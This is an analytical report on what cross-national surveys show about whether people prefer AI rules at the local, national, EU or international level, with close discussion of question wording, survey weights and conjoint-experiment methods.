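# What cross-national public opinion says about the preferred level of AI governance

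## Levels of AI governance and how opinion about them is measured

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, treaties and institutions that societies use to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Researchers have been asking the public about it for about a decade. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of 218 opinion studies from 2014 to 2023, with some 1,800 questions between them. Part of this research concerns the level of governance, meaning whether the rules should be made by a city or state, a national government, a regional body such as the European Union (EU), or many countries acting together. Answers about the preferred level seem to contradict one another, and much of the contradiction comes from differences in what researchers asked.

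### The four levels in late 2026

The local level includes cities, states and provinces. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. At the national level, South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect the same month and places duties on companies that use AI in sensitive fields such as health care and hiring.

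A regional rule covers a group of neighbouring countries. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, binds companies in all 27 member states. Its provisions take effect in stages, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026.

There is plenty of activity at the international level but very little binding law. The United Nations (UN) held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, reports that more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states attended. The next session is due in New York in May 2027. A new UN scientific panel presented a report in Geneva that 40 experts had written in three months, according to *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance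 system* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The Dialogue cannot make law. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a forum where governments, companies and scientists exchange practices and review evidence but do not negotiate or draft treaties.

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened for signature a Framework Convention on AI, which it calls the first legally binding international treaty in the field. Parties must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess its risks repeatedly, and give affected people a way to complain. By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention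 on Artificial Intelligence* showed only one ratification, the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

In practice the levels overlap. When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would use the AI Act, a regional law, to apply the international treaty to private companies. People can therefore consistently want rules at several levels at once. A survey question that allows only one answer makes them choose between levels, which governments do not always have to do.

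### Four things a survey can measure

An endorsement question lets people approve of several levels at once. The largest example is a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, reported in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). Respondents separately rated their agreement with five versions of the statement "I think AI systems should be regulated by...", which named international law, the national government and existing regulators, industry, a combination of industry and government, and a dedicated AI regulator. Overall, a majority agreed with each option, counting those who only somewhat agreed.

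Forced-choice questions require people to pick one option over another. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed respondents in seven countries pairs of regulatory proposals, some national and some international, and asked, "Which of these two proposals for regulating AI in [domain] do you prefer?" Pollsters also use simpler versions. In a July 2023 survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, US voters read arguments for both levels; 41% preferred international regulation, 24% preferred national regulation, and about a third took neither side.

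Endorsement and forced-choice questions can produce opposite rankings from the same opinions. For example, in a group of 100 people, 60 might approve of both national and international rules but prefer national ones, 20 approve only of international rules, 10 approve only of national rules, and 10 want neither. Asked which rules they approve of, 80 would endorse international rules and 70 would endorse national ones. If they had to choose one, and those who want neither split evenly, 75 would choose national rules and 25 international ones.

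Trust in a named regulator is another separate measure, and surveys often measure something related instead. Gillespie and colleagues asked how much confidence people had in their government and other bodies "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public", which treats the government mainly as a user of AI. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about trust in the government, the UN and technology companies on a seven-point scale. A more direct question would be "How much confidence do you have in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively?" Dreksler and colleagues report that when pollsters asked British adults a similar question, 68% had little or no confidence.

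Survey questions about a specific agreement are the closest to the decisions a legislature makes. An example could be "Should Norway ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, even if the United States and China stay out?" Respondents' answers depend on the agreement's text and its other members, as well as on how much they favor cooperation in general.

A voter in Oslo might agree that international law should regulate AI, and prefer international rules to national ones, because most of the systems she uses come from abroad and Norway alone has little influence over the companies behind them. She might also trust the Norwegian government most, because she can vote it out, and oppose ratifying the convention, because military AI worries her most and the treaty does not cover national defence. These views are consistent because they concern different things. She wants rules that reach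 beyond Norway, trusts her own government most to apply them honestly, and objects to one particular treaty. A newspaper could present her as an internationalist or as an opponent of AI treaties, depending on which question the pollster asked.

A respondent might also want international cooperation without expecting it. Dreksler and colleagues report that 64% of British adults in September 2023 thought international governments were doing too little to regulate AI, and another survey found 58% sceptical that countries can work together effectively on AI safety.

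### Panels, weights and medians

Both the Melbourne and KPMG survey and the seven-country experiment used online panels, pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Researchers set quotas so that the sample contains, say, the right number of women under 35, but quotas only control the traits that researchers choose. Gillespie and colleagues matched their samples, of a little over 1,000 people per country, on age, gender and region. Half of their respondents had a university education. Lundgren and Tallberg added education to their quotas and still fell short, with 5% of their Indian respondents in the lowest of three education bands and 58% in the highest.

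Survey weights correct for such gaps by making some answers count for more than others. If people with little schooling make up a fifth of a population but a twentieth of the sample, each of them counts about four times. As a result, a handful of respondents may represent millions of people. In the seven-country experiment, weights in India ranged from 0.28 to 17.4, while no respondent in the United States counted even twice. A standard approximation of the effect on precision divides the sample size by one plus the squared spread of the weights. By this measure, the 2,060 Indian respondents provide about as much information as 307 equally weighted ones, and the 2,010 German respondents about as much as 1,960. The Indian estimates are therefore much less precise than the sample size suggests, though it is somewhat reassuring that the pattern pointed the same way when Lundgren and Tallberg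 dropped the weights.

Cross-national studies often summarize many countries in one number. Some report the average across countries, and others report the median, which is the figure for the middle country when all are ranked. The two can be close, as in the Melbourne and KPMG data, where the average share who think AI regulation is necessary is 70% and the median is 71%. But a median counts every country once, whatever its population, so India, where only 48% saw a need for regulation, has the same weight as Estonia. A median of 71% therefore does not mean that 71% of the people living in those countries hold the view.

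### Yes-saying and conjoint experiments

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey offers, which inflates endorsement figures. Because this tendency varies between countries, it can also create false differences between publics. Gillespie and colleagues found that majorities in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates thought AI regulation is needed, and that majorities also thought there is already too much of it. A person can hold both views, but a tendency to agree would produce the same result. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to rate proposals one by one and found that Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did. The researchers attributed this to response style.

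In an October 2022 survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, 71% of respondents worldwide disagreed with the statement that AI regulation is not needed. People who agree with survey statements out of habit would have agreed with this one, so that habit cannot fully explain support for regulation.

A forced choice deals with the problem more thoroughly, since nobody can agree with both options. A conjoint experiment builds on this by asking respondents to choose between proposals whose features vary at random. In Lundgren and Tallberg's version, each proposal had an aim (protecting people's safety or promoting innovation), an author (government or technology firms) and a level (national or international), which makes eight possible proposals. Each respondent chose between two different proposals nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Because the features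 are combined at random, proposals that aim at safety and those that aim at innovation are on average alike in everything else, so researchers can estimate the effect of each feature separately.

The analysis is then mostly counting. Researchers work out how often people chose a proposal when it aimed at safety and how often when it aimed at innovation. The gap was 12 percentage points, or roughly 56% against 44%. That gap is the feature effect: the change in the chance that people choose a proposal when one feature changes. (The technical name is the average marginal component effect, and each of the two shares is a marginal mean.)

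Feature effects are easy to misread. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not decide the choice and those pairs pulled both shares towards 50%. Where the aims differed, the safety proposal must have won about 60% of the time, a wider margin than the 12-point effect. A small effect may also mean either that the public barely cares about the feature or that two groups of similar size with strong opposing views cancel each other out.

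Conjoint data are noisy too. Only 61% of respondents passed a fairly strict attention check, and people chose the first proposal on the screen 56% of the time, whatever it contained. Random placement spreads that bias evenly across the features. Inattention seems to weaken the measured preferences more than it distorts them, because Lundgren and Tallberg found the same preferences, slightly stronger, among respondents who passed the check.

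### Answers on an unfamiliar subject

Few respondents know anything about AI rules when they answer these questions. Gillespie and colleagues found that 83% of people across the 47 countries knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. Awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China. The Czech figure was this low even though the EU's AI Act, which covers the country, had been in force for several months when the survey began in November 2024.

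On average, 43% agreed that existing rules and safeguards were adequate, and only 19% gave a neutral reply. Since no more than 17% knew of any rule, at least a quarter of all respondents must have called the safeguards adequate without knowing of any. They probably drew on cues in the question and on their views of other things, such as their government, technology companies or foreign powers, rather than answering at random.

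Dreksler and colleagues warn that simple differences in terminology can produce very different responses. Responses also depend on the application of AI. In the July 2023 survey of US voters, 41% supported international regulation of AI in general and 60% supported it for military uses such as nuclear weapons. The Melbourne and KPMG survey randomly assigned each respondent to questions about generative AI, AI in health care, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general, and none of these is about weapons. Its figures on international law therefore cover partly different technologies from those of an experiment that includes warfare.

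Agreement also means something different when a question mentions a sacrifice. Lundgren and Tallberg measured internationalism, the willingness to have one's country work with others on global problems, by asking whether it should do so "even if this reduces [country]'s national sovereignty". The Melbourne and KPMG item on international law mentions no sacrifice. Neither study specified whether "international" meant a binding treaty or a yearly meeting, so respondents had to decide for themselves. Comparisons between groups who answered the same question are safer than any single percentage, provided that the question means the same thing in each language. To check this, Gillespie and colleagues had one translator put the survey into each language and another translate it back into English.

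## Support for rules at each level when people can choose several

Across the 47 countries in the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 76% of people agreed that international law should regulate AI, and 69% agreed that their government or its existing regulators should. Respondents could approve of every option on the list, and most approved of several, so the 76% does not measure how many prefer international law to the other options.

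### Results from 47 countries

Gillespie and colleagues collected the answers between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Respondents rated the five statements about who should regulate AI on a seven-point scale. The researchers counted the three points on the agreeing side as agreement, the three on the other side as disagreement, and the middle point as neutral.

| AI should be regulated by | Disagree | Neutral | Agree |
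|---|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 9% | 15% | 76% |
| Co-regulation by industry, government and regulators | 12% | 17% | 71% |
| The government and/or existing regulators | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| Industry that uses or develops AI | 18% | 17% | 65% |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 15% | 21% | 64% |

International law came first in most countries, with agreement ranging from 60% to 86% by country. With about 1,000 respondents per country, each national figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so even the lowest is a fairly safe majority. The order of the five options within a single country is less certain, because small differences between them may be due to chance.

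Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people may favor international law because they see that national rules would not reach many AI services, which operate across borders and often belong to companies based abroad. This is plausible, but it is the researchers' interpretation, not a reason respondents gave.

The university and KPMG's international and Australian organisations helped fund the research, which Gillespie and colleagues write that the university team conducted independently. KPMG sells advice on AI governance, so it may benefit when organisations worry about regulation, but it has no obvious stake in whether the rules are national or international.

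The 76% figure covers only the countries surveyed, of which 25 are European and only three are African. In some places the respondents also differ from the population. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of AI data, notes that the Nigerian sample was disproportionately urban and more educated than the country's population. Such a sample reveals little about what rural Nigerians think of international law, or whether they have a view on it.

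### How far the answers overlap

The five agreement figures add up to 345%, so the average respondent agreed with about three and a half of the five options. Since 76 and 69 add up to 145, at least 45% of people must have agreed with both international law and regulation by their government. By the same arithmetic, at least 41% must have agreed with both international law and regulation by the industry. The true overlaps are probably larger, because people who agree with one such statement tend to agree with others.

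Gillespie and colleagues nevertheless write that people in most countries "express a preference" for government regulation or co-regulation over industry self-regulation or an independent regulator. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, a summary of the same study, also describes the first two as "typically preferred". But respondents did not have to choose between the options. More people agreed with some than with others, and many agreed with more than one.

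The seven-point gap between international law and national government needs the same care. The survey's totals are compatible with very different publics:

- At one extreme, 69% of people agreed with both levels, 7% agreed only with international law, and nobody agreed only with national government.
- At the other extreme, 45% agreed with both, 31% agreed only with international law, and 24% agreed only with national government.

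In the first case hardly anyone distinguishes between the levels, while in the second more than half the public does. In both cases, enough people agreed with both levels to determine which would get more support if everyone had to choose one, but their answers don't show which they would choose.

The two options also differ in more than level, because one names a type of rule, "international law and regulation", and the other names the people in charge, "the government and/or existing regulators". Someone who would welcome a national AI law but dislikes the current government might hesitate to choose the second option, whereas international law isn't tied to that government. The survey would have needed to offer "national law and regulation" as well to isolate the effect of level. The difference in wording could account for a seven-point gap even if people had no preference between the levels.

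### Why even industry won a majority

Support for regulation by industry is the oddest of the five results. Gillespie and colleagues treat this option as self-regulation, and 65% of people agreed with it. On its own, this would suggest that the public is happy for technology companies to regulate themselves.

Two other surveys make that reading doubtful. In October and November 2023, researchers at the University of Toronto surveyed nearly 24,000 people in 21 countries. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI*, respondents preferred technology companies to regulate AI. Yet when asked directly, only 21% said they trusted these companies to regulate themselves.

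The second survey comes from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society. In April 2025, AlgoSoc questioned 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. Its *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports that respondents rejected the idea that companies should be free to develop AI without government restrictions and wanted the government to decide when AI is safe. They also wanted developers to design systems that are safe and respect users' rights.

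These findings concern governments and companies, so they cannot show which level of government people favour. They do suggest that many people probably took the industry option to mean that companies have a duty to behave responsibly, in addition to doing whatever the authorities require. If so, people who agreed with "international law" may often have meant only that it should play some part.

Disagreement separates the options somewhat better than agreement does. Twice as many people disagreed with regulation by industry (18%) as with international law (9%). Subtracting disagreement from agreement moves industry to last place at 47 points, just behind the independent regulator at 49. It also widens international law's lead over national government from seven points to 12.

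### Agreement without a felt need for rules

People agreed easily, as another question in the same survey shows. Only 70% of respondents said AI regulation is needed, while 17% said it is not and 13% were unsure. More people therefore wanted international law to regulate AI than thought AI needs regulation.

At least 6% of respondents must have agreed that international law should regulate AI without agreeing that regulation is needed. In India the share was at least 12%, because only 48% of Indians saw a need for regulation and no country had less than 60% agreement on international law. These answers can be consistent. The phrase "should be regulated by" implies that AI will be regulated, so a sceptic can take the statement to mean that if AI is regulated, international law should be involved. The 76% who agreed with international law therefore include some people who may not want any rules,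 so the figure may overstate support for new international rules.

People's tendency to agree with survey statements may also have raised the figures, but respondents did not agree with every statement. In advanced economies, only 20% agreed that there is already too much regulation of AI, and 45% disagreed.

People find it harder to reject options when everything on the list sounds sensible. In another part of the survey, Gillespie and colleagues listed eight safeguards that might make people more willing to trust an AI system, including human oversight, staff training and compliance with international AI standards. For seven of the eight, between 82% and 86% of people agreed. Answers this similar show that people like safeguards, but not which one matters most to them. Answers to the question about regulators varied more, with 12 points between the first option and the last, but that question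 has some of the same weakness.

The survey shows that few people object to international AI law in principle. In the average country, only one person in 11 disagreed with it, the lowest opposition to any of the five options. A government that proposed international rules would not begin with a hostile public in any of these 47 countries. Gillespie and colleagues describe a "strong public mandate" for international and national regulation. That seems too strong, because the question included no cost, specific treaty or enforcement body.

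### Other polls on national and international rules

Support for international rules is lower in other polls. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, an online database, groups 1,785 poll questions from 50 countries by similar meaning and averages the answers in each group. Agreement averages 61.6% across ten questions on international AI governance, from ten countries, and 59.5% across another four on an international treaty to regulate AI. The four treaty questions all come from a single country, so the small difference between the two averages means little.

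The database also includes questions with no international element, which allow a rough comparison. Support for a federal AI agency averages 63.3%, again in one country. Support for AI regulation in general averages 62.9% in one group of questions and 73% in another. In these figures, international rules are no more popular than other rules, and may be slightly less so. Because the groups mix different countries, years and wordings, the comparison cannot disprove the Melbourne and KPMG result, but it is a reason to doubt that the word "international" makes AI rules more attractive.

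At the national level, *Click, Trust, Rule* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025) reports that 82% of respondents agreed with the statement "My government needs to do more to regulate AI". The polling company Ipsos surveyed 13,515 internet users in 16 economies between 21 February and 7 March 2025. The Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council of Canada and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, sponsored the survey.

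That is 13 points more than the 69% in the Melbourne and KPMG survey who agreed that the government or existing regulators should regulate AI. The surveys took place only a few weeks apart, so a sudden change of opinion is unlikely to explain the difference, but they covered different countries and used different statements. A person can think the government should do more than it does now while hoping that somebody else will take the lead.

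These questions did not ask people to rank levels of governance, so the gap between the 82% for national action and the 76% for international law does not show that people favour national rules. The Melbourne and KPMG figures alone do not show that people favour international rules either.

Much of the agreement was also mild. In the Ipsos survey, 37% agreed strongly that their government needs to do more and 44% agreed somewhat. Regions differed more in how strongly people agreed than in overall agreement, which was between 80% and 86% in every region. In Africa, where the sample was about 1,000 internet users in Kenya and South Africa, 51% agreed strongly, compared with 35% or 36% in the other regions.

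The three investigators' article about their results, *Ipsos Global Survey* (2025), reports that support for regulation is strongest in "Africa and the Middle East", although none of the 16 economies is in the Middle East. The article also lists international cooperation among the things that would make AI safe to use. That is the investigators' own recommendation, and the 82% does not directly support it, because the statement was about each respondent's own government.

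Some survey questions mention global action without measuring which level of governance people prefer. In October 2023, shortly before the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, commissioned Deltapoll to run a poll in nine countries. One statement in the poll called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a "global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. In the resulting report, *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, agreement ranges from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and disagreement never exceeds 13%. But someone who agreed with the statement might want a treaty, a national safety law or simply more research.

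### Regional rules and the European Union

Gillespie and colleagues did not include a regional option, although 22 of their 47 countries belong to the EU, which already has a regional AI law, the AI Act. A Portuguese respondent who supports the Act could agree with "international law and regulation", since Portugal adopted it together with other countries. They could also agree with "the government and/or existing regulators", since national authorities enforce much of it, or with both options. Some of the 76% may therefore be support for EU law, and respondents in Portugal and Japan may have had quite different things in mind when they agreed with international regulation.

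In the 2026 digital policy edition of Eurobarometer, the EU's regular poll of its citizens, the European Commission found that 80% of Europeans think AI development should be carefully regulated to ensure safety, even if this constrains developers. The finding concerns how strict the rules should be and doesn't show who Europeans think should write them.

Another Eurobarometer survey from 2026 comes closer, though its subject is social media. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, reports that 63% of Europeans want EU rules that restrict children's access to social media by age, either through a ban below a certain age (36%) or through delayed access (27%). Only 13% would rather leave the matter to parents and schools without further EU intervention. This shows that most Europeans accept EU action on a sensitive technology issue that affects family life. It does not show that they prefer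 EU rules to national ones, because the answers that the EEAS lists do not include national rules.

In *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI*, English, Posthofen and colleagues describe YouGov surveys from the second half of 2025 that asked about regulating large technology companies. Respondents chose between enforcing the rules even at the risk of annoying Donald Trump and taking a softer approach to improve relations with him. The question was about enforcement by the EU in EU countries and by the respondent's own country elsewhere.

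| Country | Enforcer in the question | Enforce the rules | Take a softer approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | United Kingdom | 75% | 9% |
| Australia | Australia | 74% | 11% |
| Netherlands | EU | 68% | 10% |
| Canada | Canada | 66% | 15% |
| Spain | EU | 65% | 18% |
| Germany | EU | 64% | 11% |
| France | EU | 53% | 17% |
| Italy | EU | 53% | 15% |
| Romania | EU | 43% | 29% |

Average support for enforcement is 58% in the six EU countries and 72% in the other three. This gap is weak evidence that people are less comfortable with enforcement by a regional body than by their own country. The three countries outside the EU are all largely English-speaking, and English and colleagues find that English-speaking publics are more pessimistic about the effects of AI. English and colleagues also think Trump's unpopularity explains a significant part of the support for enforcement, and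 he may be more unpopular in some countries than in others. The Dutch were also slightly keener on enforcement by the EU than Canadians were on enforcement by Canada.

Differences within the EU may be more informative, since people in all six countries considered the same enforcer. Support was 25 points higher in the Netherlands than in Romania. Trust in the EU may partly explain this gap. Pew Research Center (2025) found that about seven in ten people in Germany and the Netherlands trust the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with about four in ten in Italy and Greece.

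None of these polls compares support for EU rules with support for national ones. A pollster could easily do this by asking a random half of Dutch respondents whether the EU should set the rules for AI, and the other half whether the Netherlands should. Any large difference between the halves would come from the level of governance, not from the country or the subject. The same design would work for the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which none of the questions above cover.

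### Local and state rules

Survey evidence is thinnest for the local level. The Melbourne and KPMG question had no option for cities, states or provinces. None of the 37 groups in the Ready Research database is named for local or state rules, or for a choice between EU and national rules. All five options in the Melbourne and KPMG survey won majorities, so a sixth option naming state or local authorities might well have won one too. The lack of results on local rules is therefore not evidence that people do not want them.

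The omission matters most in federal countries. An American who agrees that "the government" should regulate AI could mean the federal government or their state government, and the two have openly clashed over the subject. According to AlgoSoc, a 2025 attempt to ban state regulation of AI for ten years through President Trump's main budget bill failed. His administration's AI action plan then revived the idea of a moratorium on state AI laws.

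A survey across all 50 US states provides some indirect evidence. In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project, run by university researchers, asked Americans whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. According to Stanford HAI, 41% said not far enough and 27% said too far, while more than a third of respondents in many states were unsure. In every state, more people worried about too little federal regulation than about too much.

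The states were also fairly similar. The share who feared that federal rules would go too far was highest in New York and Tennessee, at 31%, and the share who feared they would not go far enough was highest in Missouri and Washington, at 48%. The two states in each pair usually vote for different parties. Stanford HAI also found that party affiliation made no significant difference among individuals. Republicans and Democrats often disagree about how much the federal government should do, so respondents may have been thinking more about AI than about the federal government's proper role.

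The 41% is much lower than the Ipsos result, in which 80% of North Americans agreed that their government needs to do more to regulate AI. Canadians cannot account for the difference, because Ipsos had about 1,000 respondents in each country, so at least 60% of the Americans must have agreed even if every Canadian did. The difference more likely comes from how the questions were asked. Ipsos presented one statement in favour of more regulation, whereas the 50-state survey gave equal weight to the opposite worry and let people answer that they were not sure. The 50-state survey also asked people to predict what the federal government would do, which is harder than agreeing that it should do more.

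People who want stronger federal AI rules can hold opposite views on state law. Two Californians might both say that federal regulation will not go far enough. One may want Congress to set a minimum standard that California can exceed, as it already tries to do with its law on the most powerful AI models. The other may be tired of rules that differ from state to state and want one strict federal law to replace them all. They would give the same answer in the 50-state survey but vote on opposite sides of a bill to override state AI laws. To tell them apart, a pollster would have to ask whether states should keep the power to regulate AI once a federal law exists, and ask separately about Congress overriding the states without passing rules of its own.

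## Choosing between national and international rules

When people have to choose between national and international AI rules, they slightly prefer international ones. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, people were 2.9 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when it was international instead of national, and 12.5 points more likely when it aimed at safety instead of innovation. The preference for international rules is largest in South Africa, absent in the United States and reversed in China.

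### What respondents chose between

Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, a little over 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They chose countries that differ in region, political system, income and position in AI. The pooled results weight each country about equally, so they describe these seven publics together rather than world opinion.

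Before choosing, respondents read definitions of the two levels. National proposals involved "rules set nationally by each country", and international ones "rules agreed internationally by many countries". The national option therefore meant that every government, including foreign ones, would write its own rules. The international option did not specify which countries would take part or who would enforce the rules.

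Respondents then made their nine choices in three blocks, one each for the workplace, policing and warfare, in random order. Each block opened with a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that field. For warfare, the benefits were battlefield advantages, and the risks included arms races and doubts about human responsibility. One choice might be between international rules made by governments to protect people's safety and national rules made by technology firms to promote innovation. After each choice, respondents rated both proposals from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

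The experiment produced 128,151 choices, enough to detect small preferences. Lundgren and Tallberg had also registered in advance their prediction that people would favour international rules, so they are unlikely to have found the small effect by searching the data for something to report.

### How often international proposals won

As with safety, the feature effect slightly understates the lead, because both proposals often had the same level of governance. The following calculation is not Lundgren and Tallberg's, but it uses their figures to estimate how often the international proposal won against a national one.

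There were eight possible proposals, and the survey never paired a proposal with itself. Each one therefore faced one of seven others, four of which had a different level. The levels differed in four-sevenths of the pairs, or about 57%. In the other 43%, the level could not decide the choice, and proposals won half the time on average. If international proposals won a share *p* of the contests against national ones, then:

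- international proposals won 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *p* of all their contests
- national proposals won 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × (1 − *p*) of all theirs

The gap between the two is 0.57 × (2*p* − 1). Setting this equal to the measured effect of 0.0292 gives *p* = 0.526, so international proposals won about 52.6% of their contests against national ones.

| Country | Effect of "international" (points) | 95% confidence interval | Contests won by international proposals | Effect of "safety" (points) |
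|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | +7.0 | 3.9 to 10.1 | 56.1% | +14.2 |
| India | +5.4 | 2.6 to 8.2 | 54.7% | +3.0 |
| Brazil | +4.6 | 3.0 to 6.2 | 54.0% | +9.3 |
| Germany | +4.2 | 2.9 to 5.5 | 53.6% | +21.0 |
| United Kingdom | +3.4 | 0.5 to 6.2 | 52.9% | +22.2 |
| United States | +0.4 | −0.9 to 1.7 | 50.3% | +16.8 |
| China | −4.0 | −5.4 to −2.7 | 46.5% | +1.3 |
| All seven | +2.9 | 2.1 to 3.8 | 52.6% | +12.5 |

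The order of the top five countries is uncertain. Even the difference between South Africa and the United Kingdom could be due to chance, since both samples contain a few people with very large survey weights. It is much clearer that China differs from the other six, and that Americans are less drawn to international rules than Brazilians, Germans, Indians and South Africans are. The pooled figure also depends on which countries it includes. Without China, the average effect would be about 4.2 points.

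Level is a minor consideration in only some countries. In Germany and the United Kingdom, the effect of safety is at least five times as large as the effect of level. In India, level has the largest effect of the three features, because Indian respondents showed no clear preference on purpose or author. The Indian estimates are imprecise, so I would not rely heavily on them, but the differences between countries make the pooled ratio between safety and level a poor guide to any one country.

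### Internationalists and everyone else

Lundgren and Tallberg break down their results by internationalism, which helps show whether the small average effect hides groups with strong opposing views. They compared internationalists, who think their country should cooperate even if it loses some sovereignty, with people who disagreed, and left out those who answered in the middle.

Internationalists show a sizeable preference for international AI rules, while people who disagreed with internationalism show essentially none. This is partly expected, since wanting international rules for AI is close to a special case of wanting countries to cooperate. The difference suggests that many people apply their general view of cooperation to AI rather than holding a separate view about the right level for AI rules.

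Other comparisons give similar results. People who see AI as risky care much more about safety than people who see it as an opportunity, but the two groups differ less over the level of governance. Left-right ideology hardly matters. Lundgren and Tallberg also compared respondents who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with respondents who had none of these. The groups differed by more than eight points on both purpose and author, but by only 1.5 points on level, which could be due to chance.

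More surprisingly, people who put sovereignty first did not favour national rules. The proposals mentioned no threat to sovereignty, so these people may not have seen one, or some of them may treat AI as an exception.

The American result only partly fits this pattern. Internationalism is more evenly spread in the United States than in Brazil or India, where it is relatively high, so a smaller preference for international rules is unsurprising. But if American internationalists favoured international rules and other Americans were indifferent, the average would still be above zero. American internationalists may be less keen on international AI rules than those elsewhere, or Americans who put sovereignty first may lean towards national ones. Or the survey may have been too imprecise to detect a small positive effect.

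### Warfare, policing and the workplace

The preference for international rules is strongest for AI in warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. Respondents therefore chose international proposals over national ones about 54% of the time for warfare, and between 51% and 52% of the time for the other two.

One plausible reason is that a country gains little safety by restricting only its own weapons, but it can regulate its own police whatever its neighbours do. The 2023 poll of US voters that Dreksler and colleagues cite also found more support for international regulation of military AI than of AI in general. However, the Council of Europe's convention, the only binding treaty on AI, does not cover national defence, the field where people most prefer international rules.

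The two leading AI powers are exceptions here too. Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for AI in warfare, and Americans showed no significant preference.

### Why the Chinese result is not opposition

In China, people chose the international proposal about 46.5% of the time. A forced choice only shows which option people prefer, so the ratings are more useful for telling whether they dislike the other one.

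International proposals averaged about 4.7 across all seven countries, on a seven-point scale where 4 means neither support nor opposition. Chinese ratings were higher than those elsewhere, so the Chinese average for international proposals must also have been above 4. Response style probably explains the high Chinese ratings, so they are weak evidence of enthusiasm, but they give no sign of hostility.

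Chinese respondents also cared much more about who writes the rules than about whether the rules are national or international. They were 10.5 points less likely to choose a proposal when technology firms wrote it instead of the government, and four points less likely when it was international instead of national. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates imply that Chinese respondents would choose international safety rules written by governments about 54% of the time, and national safety rules written by firms about 47% of the time.

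Lundgren and Tallberg's sources classify China as a closed autocracy, and people there may hesitate to say they prefer anything over their own government's rules, even in a confidential survey. If so, their preference for national rules could be weaker than measured.

### Noise, order and majorities

About 39% of respondents failed the attention check, so careless answers may have made the effect of governance level look small. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues studied this kind of noise in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (2026). They repeated eight published experiments with American respondents and showed each person the same pair of options twice, a few moments apart. On average, people made the same choice only 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

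If people pick the option they like less with probability *t*, the measured effect equals the true effect multiplied by (1 − 2*t*). Agreement of 77% corresponds to a *t* of about 13%, so every measured effect is about 73% of its true size. If Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents were equally inconsistent, the true effect would be about 4 points for level of governance and about 17 for safety.

Clayton and colleagues found that people's consistency hardly depends on which features the options have, so noise should shrink all the effects in the same proportion. It therefore cannot explain why the level of governance matters less than safety. Inattention also doesn't explain the differences between countries very well. Indian respondents failed the attention check most often, at 53%, yet they show the second-largest preference for international rules.

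A more specific concern is that the preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger in the last block people saw than in the first. Given the pooled average, this implies an effect of roughly two points in the first block, slightly less in the second, and five in the third. People may have formed clearer views as they compared more proposals, or they may have tired and relied on a simple shortcut. If their first reactions are the better guide, international proposals won only about 52% of their contests. Block order cannot explain the stronger result on warfare, because each field was equally likely to come last.

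Another problem is that a feature effect reflects more than preferences. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, argues that it generally mixes preferences with compositional effects unrelated to what people prefer. A feature effect also combines how many people hold a preference with how much it matters to them. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that it can point in the opposite direction from what the majority wants.

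The pooled result could, in principle, be such a case. Suppose that 24 people in a group of 100 care only about the level and always choose international rules. The other 76 decide by purpose and author, and prefer national rules only when the two proposals match on both. A quarter of the contests between an international and a national proposal match in this way. The 76 choose the national proposal in those contests and split evenly in the rest, so they choose the international one 37.5% of the time. Overall, international proposals win 52.5% of the contests, almost exactly the measured share, although three-quarters of the group would vote for national rules if the level were the only difference.

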